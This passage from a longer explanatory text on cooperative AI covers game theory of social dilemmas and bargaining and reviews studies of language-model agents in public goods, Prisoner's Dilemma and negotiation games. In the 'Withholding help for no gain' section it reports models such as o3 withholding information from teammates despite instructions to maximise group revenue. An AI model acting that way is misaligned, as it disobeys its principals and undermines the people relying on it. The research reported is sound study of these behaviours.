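Removing doubt about the partner, which is enough to solve the Stag Hunt, does not help here.

### Public goods

The same incentive can arise in a group of any size. In a *public goods game*, each of N players starts with an endowment e and contributes some part of it, c, to a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by a factor α and divides the result equally among all the players, including those who gave nothing. Player i's payoff is:

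(e − cᵢ) + α × (sum of all contributions) / N

The factor α is greater than 1 but less than N. Each token contributed therefore returns α tokens to the group but only α/N, less than one token, to the player who contributed it. Every player does best by contributing nothing, although all of them would be better off if everyone contributed everything than if no one contributed.

The benchmark *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a version with three players, one token each and a factor of 1.5. Each player ends with 1.5 if all contribute and with 1 if nobody does. A lone free-rider gets 2 and a lone contributor gets 0.5, so the order of payoffs is the same as in version B. If the factor is fixed, a contributor's private return on each token shrinks as the group grows, from a half in a group of three to a twentieth in a group of thirty, although the group's gain on each token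 stays the same.

### When repetition sustains cooperation

Agents can lose the incentive to defect if they meet again. Suppose that after every round of version B there is a probability δ of another round, and that both agents play *grim trigger*, meaning they respect the limit until either exceeds it, then exceed it in every later round.

If both agents keep respecting the limit, each can expect a total of:

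2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ)

An agent that exceeds the limit now gets 3 once and then 1 in every later round:

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperation holds if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. For example, if the chance of another round is 80 percent, an agent expects 10 points from continued restraint and 7 from breaking the limit immediately.

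For other payoffs the threshold is (temptation − mutual cooperation) / (temptation − mutual defection). It falls when there is less to gain from a single defection or more to lose from the punishment. In the three-player public goods game it is (2 − 1.5)/(2 − 1), which is again 1/2.

The threat is credible because exceeding the limit is the best reply to a partner who is going to exceed it. However, it works only if the agents do not know which round is the last. If both know that round ten is the last, no punishment can follow it, so both exceed the limit in that round. Nothing they do in round nine can then change what happens in round ten, so they exceed it in round nine as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Even when the end is uncertain, constant mutual defection remains an equilibrium, so a high δ makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

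### Detection and memory

The threshold of 1/2 depends on each agent seeing every violation. Suppose an agent can hide its excess use, and its partner discovers a violation only with probability d. One violation gains 1 point immediately. If the partner discovers it, the violator loses 1 point in every later round, for an expected loss of δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation therefore holds if dδ/(1 − δ) is at least 1, which means that δ must be at least 1/(1 + d). If only a quarter of violations are discovered, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Under grim trigger, a single false report of a violation also ends cooperation permanently.

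An experiment in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) suggests that visibility affects language models too. Agents built on Google's Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource. Each paid its bid and received a share proportional to it. If two agents each value the whole resource at 2, they are in equilibrium when both bid 0.5, and each makes a profit of 0.5. If both bid 0.1 instead, each still gets half the resource but makes a profit of 0.9.

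Agents told to maximise only their current-round profit settled at the equilibrium. In other runs, the prompt told agents that there would be ten rounds and that everyone would gain if all bids fell together. Pairs of agents then came close to the best joint outcome. Larger groups did too when each agent could see every individual bid, but not when it could see only the total. This fits the theory, since an agent that sees only the total cannot tell who has bid too much. But the prompt also told the agents to match low bids and punish high ones, so Yao and colleagues tested whether agents could carry out a cooperative strategy more than whether they would find one. Purely selfish players who knew the number of rounds and reasoned backwards from the last would not have cooperated at all.

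An agent can follow grim trigger by looking only at the previous round, because each round of punishment leaves new defections for the agent to see in the next. In theory, more memory should therefore not reduce cooperation, but in some language models it does. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that, in tests without explicit reasoning, the open model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in about 99 percent of Prisoner's Dilemma rounds when it saw one past round and in 25 percent when it saw 80. The decline was uneven, and three models from the Gemma and Llama families cooperated almost all the time at every memory length.

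### Four mechanisms in CoopEval

Tewolde and colleagues compared repeated play with three other ways of making cooperation worthwhile. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The prompts told every model to maximise its own points and used neutral labels for the actions so that models could not recognise a game by name. Each model played with copies of itself and with all the others.

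Two of the four games were the Prisoner's Dilemma of version B and the three-player public goods game. The third was the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both receive that price. Otherwise, the seller who named the lower price receives that price plus 2, and the other receives the lower price minus 2. Two sellers who both name 5 get 5 each, but one who undercuts to 4 gets 6. If both name 4, either can gain by undercutting to 3, and so on until both name 2.

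In the fourth, the Trust Game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. If the first player invests and the second shares, each gets 10. If the first invests and the second keeps the returns, the second gets 20 and the first gets nothing. If the first holds back, both get 4 when the second keeps the returns, and the first gets 6 when the second shares. Only the second player is tempted to defect. The first would invest if it were sure the second would share, so it refuses out of mistrust, which is justified here because the second gets more from an investment by keeping the returns.

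In the *repetition* condition, the same agents played together over repeated rounds. Before each choice, an agent saw what everyone had done in the last three rounds and was told in the prompt that there was an 80 percent chance of another round.

*Reputation* used the same odds and the same three rounds of history, but partners changed every round. Each agent saw its new partner's recent record, so an agent that defected against one partner might be treated worse by the next. The basic version showed only the partner's own games, while the extended version also showed the records of the partner's earlier opponents. In theory, the extra records help an agent recognize when its partner defected only to punish an earlier defector, so that it doesn't punish that partner unfairly.

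A *mediator* in CoopEval was a published rule that played for any agent that delegated its move. First, each agent proposed a rule stating what the mediator would play for each possible number of delegating agents. The agents then voted for all the proposals they approved of, and the one with the most votes became available. Finally, each agent either delegated or chose its own action. A good mediator for version B respects the limit if both agents delegate and exceeds it if only one does. When the partner delegates, an agent gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by staying out. When the partner stays out, delegating is no worse than choosing its own action, because the mediator then exceeds the limit. A mediator that always respected the limit would fail, because an agent could stay out, exceed the limit and get 3 at the expense of a partner that delegated.

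*Contracts* changed the payoffs. Each agent proposed a contract that set, for every action, how much a player taking it would receive from the others or pay them. The agents voted on the proposals in the same way, and the winning contract took effect only if all of them signed it. They then played the game with the payments added, so a large enough payment could make cooperation the better choice whatever the others did.

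Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of these mechanisms can support cooperation among selfish players in equilibrium, although repetition and reputation can do so only if another round is likely enough. Their experiments met that condition, so their theory gives no reason to expect one mechanism to work much better than another.

### What the models did

The next table shows average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is what agents get if all defect and 1 is what they get if all cooperate.

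| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, basic | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | not simulated |
| Reputation, extended | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | not simulated |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
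| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, the newer models defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated in about half of its decisions, but contributed only about a fifth of the time in the public goods game.

Contracts had the best average, but mostly because of the public goods game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they did no better than mediation and only slightly better than repetition, and in the Trust Game repetition did best. Contracts and mediation did well partly because a group needs only one good proposal. In most settings, 70 to 90 percent of games had at least one proposal that every player approved. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to a mediator even when delegating would have benefited them, whereas agents accepted the winning contract more consistently.

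Reputation did worst, and the extended version did worse than the basic one. Models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. They defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against partners that had just defected. Results also worsened when future rounds were more likely, contrary to the theory. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the basic version, the average payoff fell from 1.54 to 1.32 as the chance of future rounds rose from 70 to 90 percent, where mutual defection gives 1 and mutual cooperation gives 2. Payoffs under reputation also tended to be higher when agents saw fewer past rounds. Tewolde and colleagues suggest this is because the models may handle long histories badly.

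The models could cooperate without being kind. When they explained their choices, the most common reasons they gave under every mechanism were their own payoff and the best response to the other players.

A high average can hide unequal results, especially with contracts, because payments can leave one agent with more than it would get from full cooperation and another with less than it would get from mutual defection. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85, less than the 1 it would have got if everyone had defected. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each player gets when all contribute. Both figures varied widely between runs. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too generous under contracts.

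They also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned more. The simulation began with equal numbers of all six models and, over 1,000 steps, increased the share of those with above-average payoffs. Without a mechanism, selection removed the more cooperative models and the average payoff fell from 0.07 to 0.02. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it rose to between 0.99 and 1.00, because the agents that cooperated with one another earned most and their share grew. But the simulation reused payoffs from the original games, so it does not show what would happen if developers trained new models to exploit the mechanisms.

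For comparison, the six models played a Stag Hunt in which a successful joint hunt was worth 5 to each player. Contracts were the only mechanism that failed to solve it for GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, which both averaged about 3.5 with contracts and at least 4.4 under every other mechanism. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that contracts were too complicated for the weaker models. Reputation, the least effective mechanism in the dilemmas, raised the Stag Hunt average to about 4.9 or higher. Seeing a partner's record seems to have been enough for cooperation when agents only needed reassurance, but not when they could gain by defecting.

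The researchers ran each combination of models, game and mechanism only three times, so results for particular pairs of models are uncertain, although the averages rest on more than 50,000 decisions. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and the two leading reasoning models used a low reasoning setting. The mechanisms may well rank differently for the systems of late 2026.

### Reasoning and free-riding

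Studies of earlier models had suggested that reasoning itself made models less cooperative. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models that answer directly with models that reason first. In its one-round public goods game, each of four players could keep their points or put them in a pool that was doubled and shared equally. The table shows how many times each model contributed in 100 trials.

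| Developer and models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o, o1 | 96 | 20 |
| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek: V3, R1 | 23 | 0 |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 99 | 93 |

Reasoning lowered contributions in every family, but by very different amounts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went on contributing, while DeepSeek-V3 seldom contributed even without reasoning.

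Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o work through a series of steps before deciding. With 15 steps, its contribution rate fell from 96 to 33 percent. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest. The procedure may therefore have introduced a selfish goal as well as more careful thought.

Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 agents earned more than GPT-4o agents by free-riding on them, but all the agents earned less as the number of o1 agents rose. GPT-4o agents gradually contributed less in these groups and o1 agents contributed more, so both were responding to what the others did.

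In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a less regular pattern. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game, with 20 tokens each per round. In every round, each agent chose between a group whose members could reward or punish one another and a group whose members could not. A punishment cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3. The researchers counted an agent as a free-rider in any round where it contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

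The four models without explicit reasoning never free-rode, while o1-mini did so 69 percent of the time and o1-preview 51 percent. But o3-mini free-rode 7 percent of the time at its low reasoning setting, never at medium, and 30 percent of the time at high. Its average contribution rose with the reasoning setting. At the high setting, the agents earned about 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini's high setting each come from a single run.

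CoopEval complicates this explanation, because Gemini 3 Flash defected without reasoning just as it did with it. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train even their direct-answer models on examples of reasoning. Another likely cause of defection is the instruction to maximise one's own points. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their agents no goal, so each model had to supply its own. A high contribution in their game may therefore reflect a model's default reading of the task more than its willingness to give up points when told to maximise them.

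*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested how a stated goal affects cooperation. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, an average of 20 per player, everyone keeps their remaining units. If it falls short, everyone loses them with a known probability. When that probability is zero, contributing only lowers a player's own payoff. Under a neutrally worded prompt with no stated goal, Claude Haiku 4.5 still contributed 18.0 units at zero risk and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed 19.9. When the prompt added that only the agent's own final payoff mattered, these amounts fell to 0.3 and 1.4. Qwen3-235B also gave much less, but Grok 4.20 still gave about 37 units. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed almost nothing at zero risk under either prompt.

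These results suggest that the wording of the task explains part of the difference between the studies, but they do not isolate the effect of reasoning. For that, researchers would need to give current models the same explicit goal and vary only how much the models reason.

### Whether agents respond to what others contribute

An agent that defects for gain should contribute only when contributing earns it more than withholding. In the game that Huynh and colleagues used, which choice earns more depends on the risk. If the other five players contribute their fair share of 20 units each, an agent does best to contribute nothing when the risk is below 1/2 and exactly 20 units when it is above. Under the standard prompt, four of the five models contributed about the same amount at every positive level of risk. When asked separately, several of them correctly identified the choice that earned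 more, but they contributed the same as before.

The models responded more to their partners than to the risk, but seldom in the way that would have earned them the most. Huynh and colleagues had each model play with five scripted players. When these players always gave 4 units, the group was certain to reach its target without the model's help, yet no model consistently kept everything. GPT-5.6 Luna came closest, contributing 4.5 units on average. Grok 4.20 contributed about 16 units after the outcome was settled. Some of this waste may have come from arithmetic errors, because the prompt did not show the running total. Across 1,000 games with scripted partners, the models played perfectly in only 186, and in all of those the best choice was the fair share that most models tended to contribute anyway.

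Some agents free-rode. When grouped with five generous Grok agents, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 10.5 units, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also contributed less than the fair share. Qwen3-235B usually paid 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, whether or not the group still needed the money. Five Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents playing with one Qwen agent reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, while all-Gemini groups always reached it. In games with a 90 percent risk of loss, an agent that withheld a decisive last payment saved 2 units but would almost certainly lose about 20 other units. This hurt the other players as defection would, but the agent that caused the failure lost too.

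Huynh and colleagues also simulated selection, and the results depended on the size of the population. In a population of six agents, all playing in one group, selection favoured Qwen because the agent that contributes least always earns more than its groupmates. At 90 percent risk, groups selected this way reached the target in 47 percent of games, compared with 76 percent for models chosen at random. In a population of 30 that mixed at random, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk. Unlike CoopEval's mechanisms, which changed the payoff from defecting, these simulations kept the rules the same and changed only the population.

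### Withholding help for no gain

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents had nothing to gain by defecting. Ten copies of a model each held different pieces of information and needed pieces from one another to finish their tasks. There was no penalty for sending a piece, the sender kept its own copy, and all the agents were instructed to maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program that always asked, shared and submitted on time completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved 79 percent of that, o3-mini 50 percent and the more capable o3 only 17 percent.

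Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the system answered every request automatically, o3 reached 95 percent of the best possible result, so it could handle the rest of the task. When the system made all the requests and the agents only had to answer them, o3 reached 15 percent. The researchers conclude that several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by doing so.

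The evidence on o3-mini is harder to interpret. The model answered about 95 percent of requests in the ordinary game, but reached only 17 percent of the best result when the system made the requests. The low score may reflect difficulty handling so many requests at once rather than a consistent tendency not to share.

When models deliberately withheld information, they were failing to follow their instructions, which is the vertical problem between an agent and its principal. This was not defection as defined here, because withholding did not raise the agent's payoff. A small payment for each piece shared improved the results of models that withheld information, while models that handled the task poorly did better with explicit instructions on when to ask, send and submit. In a true Prisoner's Dilemma, the payment would have to outweigh the gain from defecting.

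## Distributional disputes: several good agreements and no accepted way to choose

In version C of the computing cluster, neither agent can gain by breaking an agreement, but each firm prefers a different data format and neither agent has a reason to be the one that gives way.

### Bargaining problems

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* defines a *bargaining problem* as a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria over which the principals have conflicting preferences. Version C fits this definition. Version A does not, because the firms' preferences do not conflict, and version B does not either, because it has only one equilibrium.

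The standard example is the Battle of the Sexes, in which a couple want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. Stastny and colleagues call it Bach or Stravinsky and distinguish a symmetric version, in which each player gives up the same amount by accepting the other's favourite, from an asymmetric one.

| Symmetric version | Player 2: Bach | Player 2: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
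| Player 1: Bach | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

In the Battle of the Sexes, the players get nothing if both insist on their own favourite or if both give way. As in the game with two machines, this is a problem for copies of one model, because they tend to make the same choice. Sinishaw and colleagues found that some models did badly in the Battle of the Sexes in self-play.

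Randomising independently does not help the players much. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each picks its own favourite with probability 3/5. They choose the same option 48 percent of the time and get an average payoff of 1.2 each, less than the 2 a player gets by giving way to a partner who insists.

A single coin that both players can see works much better. If heads means Bach and tails means Stravinsky, they always match and average 2.5 each. Neither gains by ignoring the coin while the other follows it, because they would then mismatch. Game theorists call this a *correlated equilibrium*. It gives the players the highest possible total and treats them alike, so it is hard to object to.

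In version C, the asymmetric version, matching on the first format gives Firm 1 a payoff of 4 and Firm 2 a payoff of 1, while matching on the second gives each firm 2. A shared fair coin still prevents mismatches, with expected payoffs of 3 for Firm 1 and 1.5 for Firm 2. But Firm 2 can complain that it gets half as much as Firm 1, and Firm 1 can complain that using the second format lowers the total. A coin weighted 70 to 30 would prevent mismatches just as well, so the firms can now argue about the odds.

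### Four rules for choosing

The firms could settle the argument by adopting a welfare function, a rule that scores outcomes for the group. Most welfare functions measure each party's gain from its *disagreement point*, which is what it gets without an agreement and is 0 for both firms here. Suppose the firms use the first format with probability p and the second otherwise. Firm 1 then expects 2 + 2p and Firm 2 expects 2 − p, so Firm 1 prefers a higher p and Firm 2 a lower one.

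The *utilitarian* rule maximises the total payoff, 4 + p, so it always chooses the first format. The *egalitarian* rule maximises the payoff of the worse-off party. Firm 2's payoff, 2 − p, is never higher than Firm 1's, so this rule maximises 2 − p and always chooses the second format.

The *Nash* rule, named after John Nash, maximises the product of the two gains:

(2 + 2p)(2 − p) = 4 + 2p − 2p²

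Either format on its own gives a product of 4. The product is highest at p = 1/2, where the firms expect 3 and 1.5, giving 4.5.

The *Kalai-Smorodinsky* rule gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. Firm 1 could gain at most 4 and Firm 2 at most 2. An even lottery gives each firm three quarters of its maximum, so in this game the rule gives the same result as Nash's.

| Rule | Choice in version C | Expected payoffs | Property it gives up |
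|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | First format | 4, 1 | Scale invariance, resource monotonicity |
| Egalitarian | Second format | 2, 2 | Scale invariance |
| Nash | Even lottery | 3, 1.5 | Resource monotonicity |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Even lottery | 3, 1.5 | Independence of irrelevant alternatives |

Theorists defend each of these rules by the properties, or axioms, it satisfies. All four choose Pareto-optimal outcomes and are impartial, meaning that the score stays the same if the players swap names. None has all three of the other properties in the table.

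*Scale invariance* means that the choice does not depend on the units used for each party's payoffs. If Firm 2 multiplied all its payoffs by three, its preferences would not change, but the payoffs from the two matches would become 4, 3 and 2, 6. The utilitarian rule would switch to the second format, which has the larger total. The egalitarian rule would switch to a lottery that uses the first format 80 percent of the time and gives each firm 3.6. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules would keep the even lottery. Anyone who uses the utilitarian or egalitarian rule therefore needs a reason to think that the parties' payoffs are on a common scale.

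Even the invariant rules give the same result only under simple changes of scale, such as multiplying by a positive number or adding a constant. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) points out that other distortions, including those from neural networks that stand in for a person's preferences, can make these rules favour one agent disproportionately.

*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* means that removing options nobody chose does not change the choice. If the firms ruled out any lottery that used the first format more than 75 percent of the time, the even lottery would still be available, and the Nash rule would still choose it. But the most Firm 1 could get would fall from 4 to 3.5, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would now use the first format only 40 percent of the time.

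*Resource monotonicity* means that nobody loses when the available outcomes improve. Suppose Firm 2's payoff from the first format rose from 1 to 1.2. The Nash rule would then use that format 75 percent of the time, and Firm 2's expected payoff would fall from 1.5 to 1.4 even though its options had improved. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, both firms would gain.

Stastny and colleagues say without qualification that the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule has this property, but it holds only if each party's best possible payoff stays the same. If the first format became worth 6 to Firm 1 instead of 4, Firm 2's expected payoff under the rule would fall from 1.5 to about 1.43.

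Another argument for Nash's rule is that when two parties take turns making offers, their equilibrium agreement approaches the Nash outcome as they become more patient. This result predicts what skilled bargainers would settle on, not what they ought to accept. The experimental evidence on which rule people prefer is also inconclusive, according to *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a March 2021 working draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues.

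### Why impartiality does not settle the choice

Impartiality rules out some demands. Stastny and colleagues describe a game with two equilibria, whose payoffs to the two players are (15, 10) and (1, 11). The second player prefers the second equilibrium, but an impartial judge must treat (1, 11) as equivalent to (11, 1), which is worse for both players than (15, 10). So no impartial welfare function that respects Pareto improvements would select the second equilibrium.

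The same test does not work in version C. Swapping the names turns 4, 1 into 1, 4, and each of these is better than 2, 2 for one party and worse for the other. An impartial judge can therefore give a respectable reason for choosing either format, or a lottery between them.

Stastny and colleagues use the term *normative disagreement* for cases in which principals have trained their agents on inconsistent welfare functions. Distributional disputes are a broader category, since an agent can also hold out for more without appealing to any principle. Principle and self-interest may be hard to separate in practice. Firm 1 can sincerely defend the utilitarian rule and Firm 2 the egalitarian one, while each rule also selects the outcome its defender likes best.

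Normative disagreement can cause failure even when the agents are generous. Suppose Firm 1's agent follows the egalitarian rule and Firm 2's follows the utilitarian rule. Each then chooses the format that favours the other firm, and both firms get nothing.

### The 2021 experiments

Stastny and colleagues tested whether learning methods that produce cooperation in social dilemmas also work in asymmetric bargaining problems. They used four environments with two players each:

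- **Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma:** There is one obvious way to cooperate, which is for neither player to defect.
- **Coin Game:** A red and a blue player move around a grid and collect coins. A player gets 1 point for any coin but loses 2 when the other takes a coin of its colour. Both do best overall if each collects only its own colour.
- **Repeated version C:** The players choose a match again in every round.
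- **Asymmetric bargaining Coin Game:** Some coins can be collected only if both players step on them together, and these benefit one player more than the other. Other coins are for one player alone. The total is highest if the players always take the joint coins, but a rule that cares about equality would sometimes let the less favoured player take a coin for itself.

One of the learning methods was *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, or LOLA. A LOLA agent adjusts its strategy by estimating how the change will affect what the other agent learns next. Nobody gives it a welfare function, so any principle it follows emerges in training.

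The other method was a variant of *approximate Markov tit-for-tat*, which trains one strategy to maximise a chosen welfare function and another to punish. The agent switches to the punishing strategy when it detects a defection. The researchers trained some of these agents to maximise total payoff and others to maximise total payoff minus a penalty for inequality.

They then compared self-play with cross-play. To avoid favouring one welfare function, they gave a pair full marks if it did as well as possible by any of those used in that environment. In the two social dilemmas, agents typically still cooperated in cross-play. In the two bargaining problems, scores fell slightly when separately trained agents followed the same welfare function and sharply when they followed different ones.

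The draft by Stastny and colleagues gives average payoffs per round for repeated version C, based on 40 training runs or 40 pairs of agents.

| Pair of agents | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA, trained together | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| LOLA, trained separately | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| Tit-for-tat, both maximising total payoff, trained separately | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Tit-for-tat, both averse to inequality, trained separately | 2.00 | 2.00 |
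| Tit-for-tat, one of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Depending on the run, pairs of LOLA agents learned to always use the first match, always use the second, or alternate between them. Applying the utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash rules would produce these same outcomes, although nobody had given the agents any of these rules. When the researchers paired agents from separate runs, average payoffs fell by about half.

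The zeros in the last row mean that the two kinds of tit-for-tat agent failed to coordinate throughout episodes of 100 rounds. Swapping which player followed which principle did not change the result. Repetition, which can sustain cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma, did not help because neither agent could respond to a partner with a different principle.

In the bargaining Coin Game, pairs with different principles scored either 0.12 or 0.92 out of a best possible 1, depending on which player had which principle. A plausible explanation is that the favoured player, if it cares only about the total, treats it as defection when the other player claims solo coins, and punishes it. If the principles are swapped, the less favoured player never claims those coins, so there is nothing to punish. Normative disagreement therefore does harm only when the two principles lead the agents to incompatible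 actions.

The LOLA results from this environment add little. Training mostly produced egalitarian agents, and the researchers labelled the slightly less egalitarian ones utilitarian to make a comparison. Mixing the two groups caused little extra failure. The researchers also discarded tit-for-tat runs in repeated version C when training for total payoff produced the egalitarian outcome instead. That was reasonable for a test of clashing principles, but the experiment cannot show how often such clashes would arise in practice.

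### Agents that accept more than one principle

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues proposed *norm-adaptive* agents, which can follow different norms depending on what has happened so far. They define a norm as a set of acceptable strategies, a test for detecting departures from them, and a punishment for departing.

Their version of tit-for-tat receives a set of acceptable welfare functions rather than one, and starts with one of them. The agent first checks whether its partner seems to be following a different welfare function. If so, the agent picks again at random from its own set. Only then does it consider whether the partner is defecting, in which case it punishes the partner.

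Suppose both firms' agents accept the utilitarian and egalitarian rules. If they notice that they started with different rules, each picks again, and they soon reach the same one by chance. Craig Boutilier's method for pure coordination games works similarly. In repeated version C, pairs of agents with overlapping sets of acceptable rules came close to the Pareto frontier. In the bargaining Coin Game, every pair with at least one flexible agent scored 0.69 or more, compared with 0.12 for the worst pair of inflexible agents.

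The method fails when the two sets have no rule in common. If Firm 1's agent accepts only the utilitarian rule and Firm 2's accepts only the egalitarian one, picking again changes nothing because each has only one rule to pick. Larger sets that do not overlap also fail, as when one agent accepts three rules and its partner accepts three others.

### Why flexibility can be exploited

An agent that accepts several rules lets its partner choose among them. In the draft, Stastny and colleagues tested a simple protocol in which both agents announce the rules they accept. If the lists overlap, the protocol picks a shared rule at random, and otherwise each agent falls back on a default strategy. The table shows the results in version C when each firm listed either both rules or only the one that favoured it.

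| Lists announced | Firm 2: both rules | Firm 2: egalitarian only |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1: both rules | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| Firm 1: utilitarian only | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If both firms are flexible, Firm 1 can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by striking the egalitarian rule off its list, and Firm 2 can raise its payoff from 1.5 to 2 by striking off the utilitarian rule. Mutual flexibility is therefore not an equilibrium. If both firms make these changes, they get nothing. The table has two equilibria in which neither firm randomises, and in each, one firm insists and the other gives way. The payoffs are 4 and 1 if Firm 1 insists, and 2 and 2 if Firm 2 does. These are the outcomes the firms were already arguing about, so the dispute has only moved from formats to lists of rules.

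In version A, the same protocol would work perfectly, because an agent that announced it would accept either format would get 1 whatever its partner announced, and so would lose nothing by being flexible.

The protocol can cause further disputes, because agents may disagree about the odds it should give each shared rule. In some games, a lottery between two Pareto-optimal outcomes is also worse for everyone than a third outcome. Stastny and colleagues find it intuitive that a reasonable person might list both rules when there are only two, and accept the risk of exploitation, but they note that it is harder to say what is reasonable when there are many.

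More careful design can't remove the trade-off entirely. Suppose each rule recommends a plan that is an equilibrium, and each agent sticks to its own rule. Then neither agent can get more than it would by adopting its partner's rule, because if it could, the partner's plan would not be an equilibrium. With a utilitarian agent for Firm 1 and an egalitarian agent for Firm 2, this limits Firm 1's payoff to 2 and Firm 2's to 1. Even if both firms reached these limits, they would lose part of what they could have had. To do better reliably with many kinds of partners, an agent has to make concessions, and a partner that knows this can demand them.

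All these experiments assumed that each agent knew the other's payoffs. LOLA's exact version needs them in training, and the tit-for-tat agents also used them during play to tell whether the other agent was defecting or following a different principle. Outside a simulation, principals may have reasons to hide or misstate what they want. The agents were small networks or simple probability tables, people chose the welfare functions in advance, and the procedure for switching between them was fixed. The 2021 results show that the problem exists and how one remedy works, but they provide little evidence of how often today's agents would encounter the problem.

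### Principles of fairness in language models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct repetition of this test with language models, measuring what agents lose when they bargain while following different welfare functions. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) still treats negotiation between AI agents without shared norms as an open research problem.

Some evidence suggests that language models could have different principles without anyone having chosen them. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked four models to divide goods among people who valued them differently, and compared the answers with those of human subjects. In one of their examples, the division with the largest total gives two people 80 and 40, the division that is best for the worse-off person gives 45 and 65, and the most equal division gives 35 each.

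People often chose the most equal division. The models rarely did so unless it was also *envy-free*, meaning that nobody would rather have someone else's share. But when given a menu of divisions and asked for the fairest, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently preferred equal ones. So the principle a model seems to follow can depend on the form of the question. These models date from 2024 and had no stake in the result, so the study does not show how current models would bargain for a client.

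*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) is the closest test of clashing principles. In each of 600 three-round debates, two agents built on the open models Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 debated how to divide intensive-care beds, medicines and nursing hours among eight patients. One agent received documents about an ethical framework, such as utilitarianism or the view that the worst-off come first. The other had no framework, or had instructions or documents that favoured some demographic groups over others.

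When the agent that put the worst-off first faced a biased partner, its final proposal met on average 59 percent of the needs of the patient who fared worst, compared with 6 percent for the biased agent's final proposal. Chaki and colleagues emphasise that debate partly moderated bias, but the two proposals stayed far apart here. Agents with a framework also followed it imperfectly. Those with utilitarian documents scored 5.17 on expected survival, the measure that matched their framework, which was less than the 5.54 scored by agents told to give extra weight to disadvantaged patients.

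This set-up differs from normative disagreement in two ways. A biased agent does not follow a rival impartial principle, and the agents lost nothing by failing to agree, because each submitted its own final proposal.

### Language models in bargaining games

Other studies test whether language models can settle on one of several agreements when the players rank those agreements differently. In the repeated Battle of the Sexes, alternating between each player's favourite outcome treats both players alike. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) reported that GPT-4 tended to stick to its own favourite and failed to coordinate with a simple partner that alternated. The problem remained when the researchers changed the prompts and payoffs.

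Later agents have often coordinated. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) reports that agents played some equilibrium of the game in every round from 190 to 200, although they had to learn the payoffs from noisy results. That measure does not show which player did better. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), agents generally coordinated in the Battle of the Sexes, but much less often when their prompts gave them selfish personalities.

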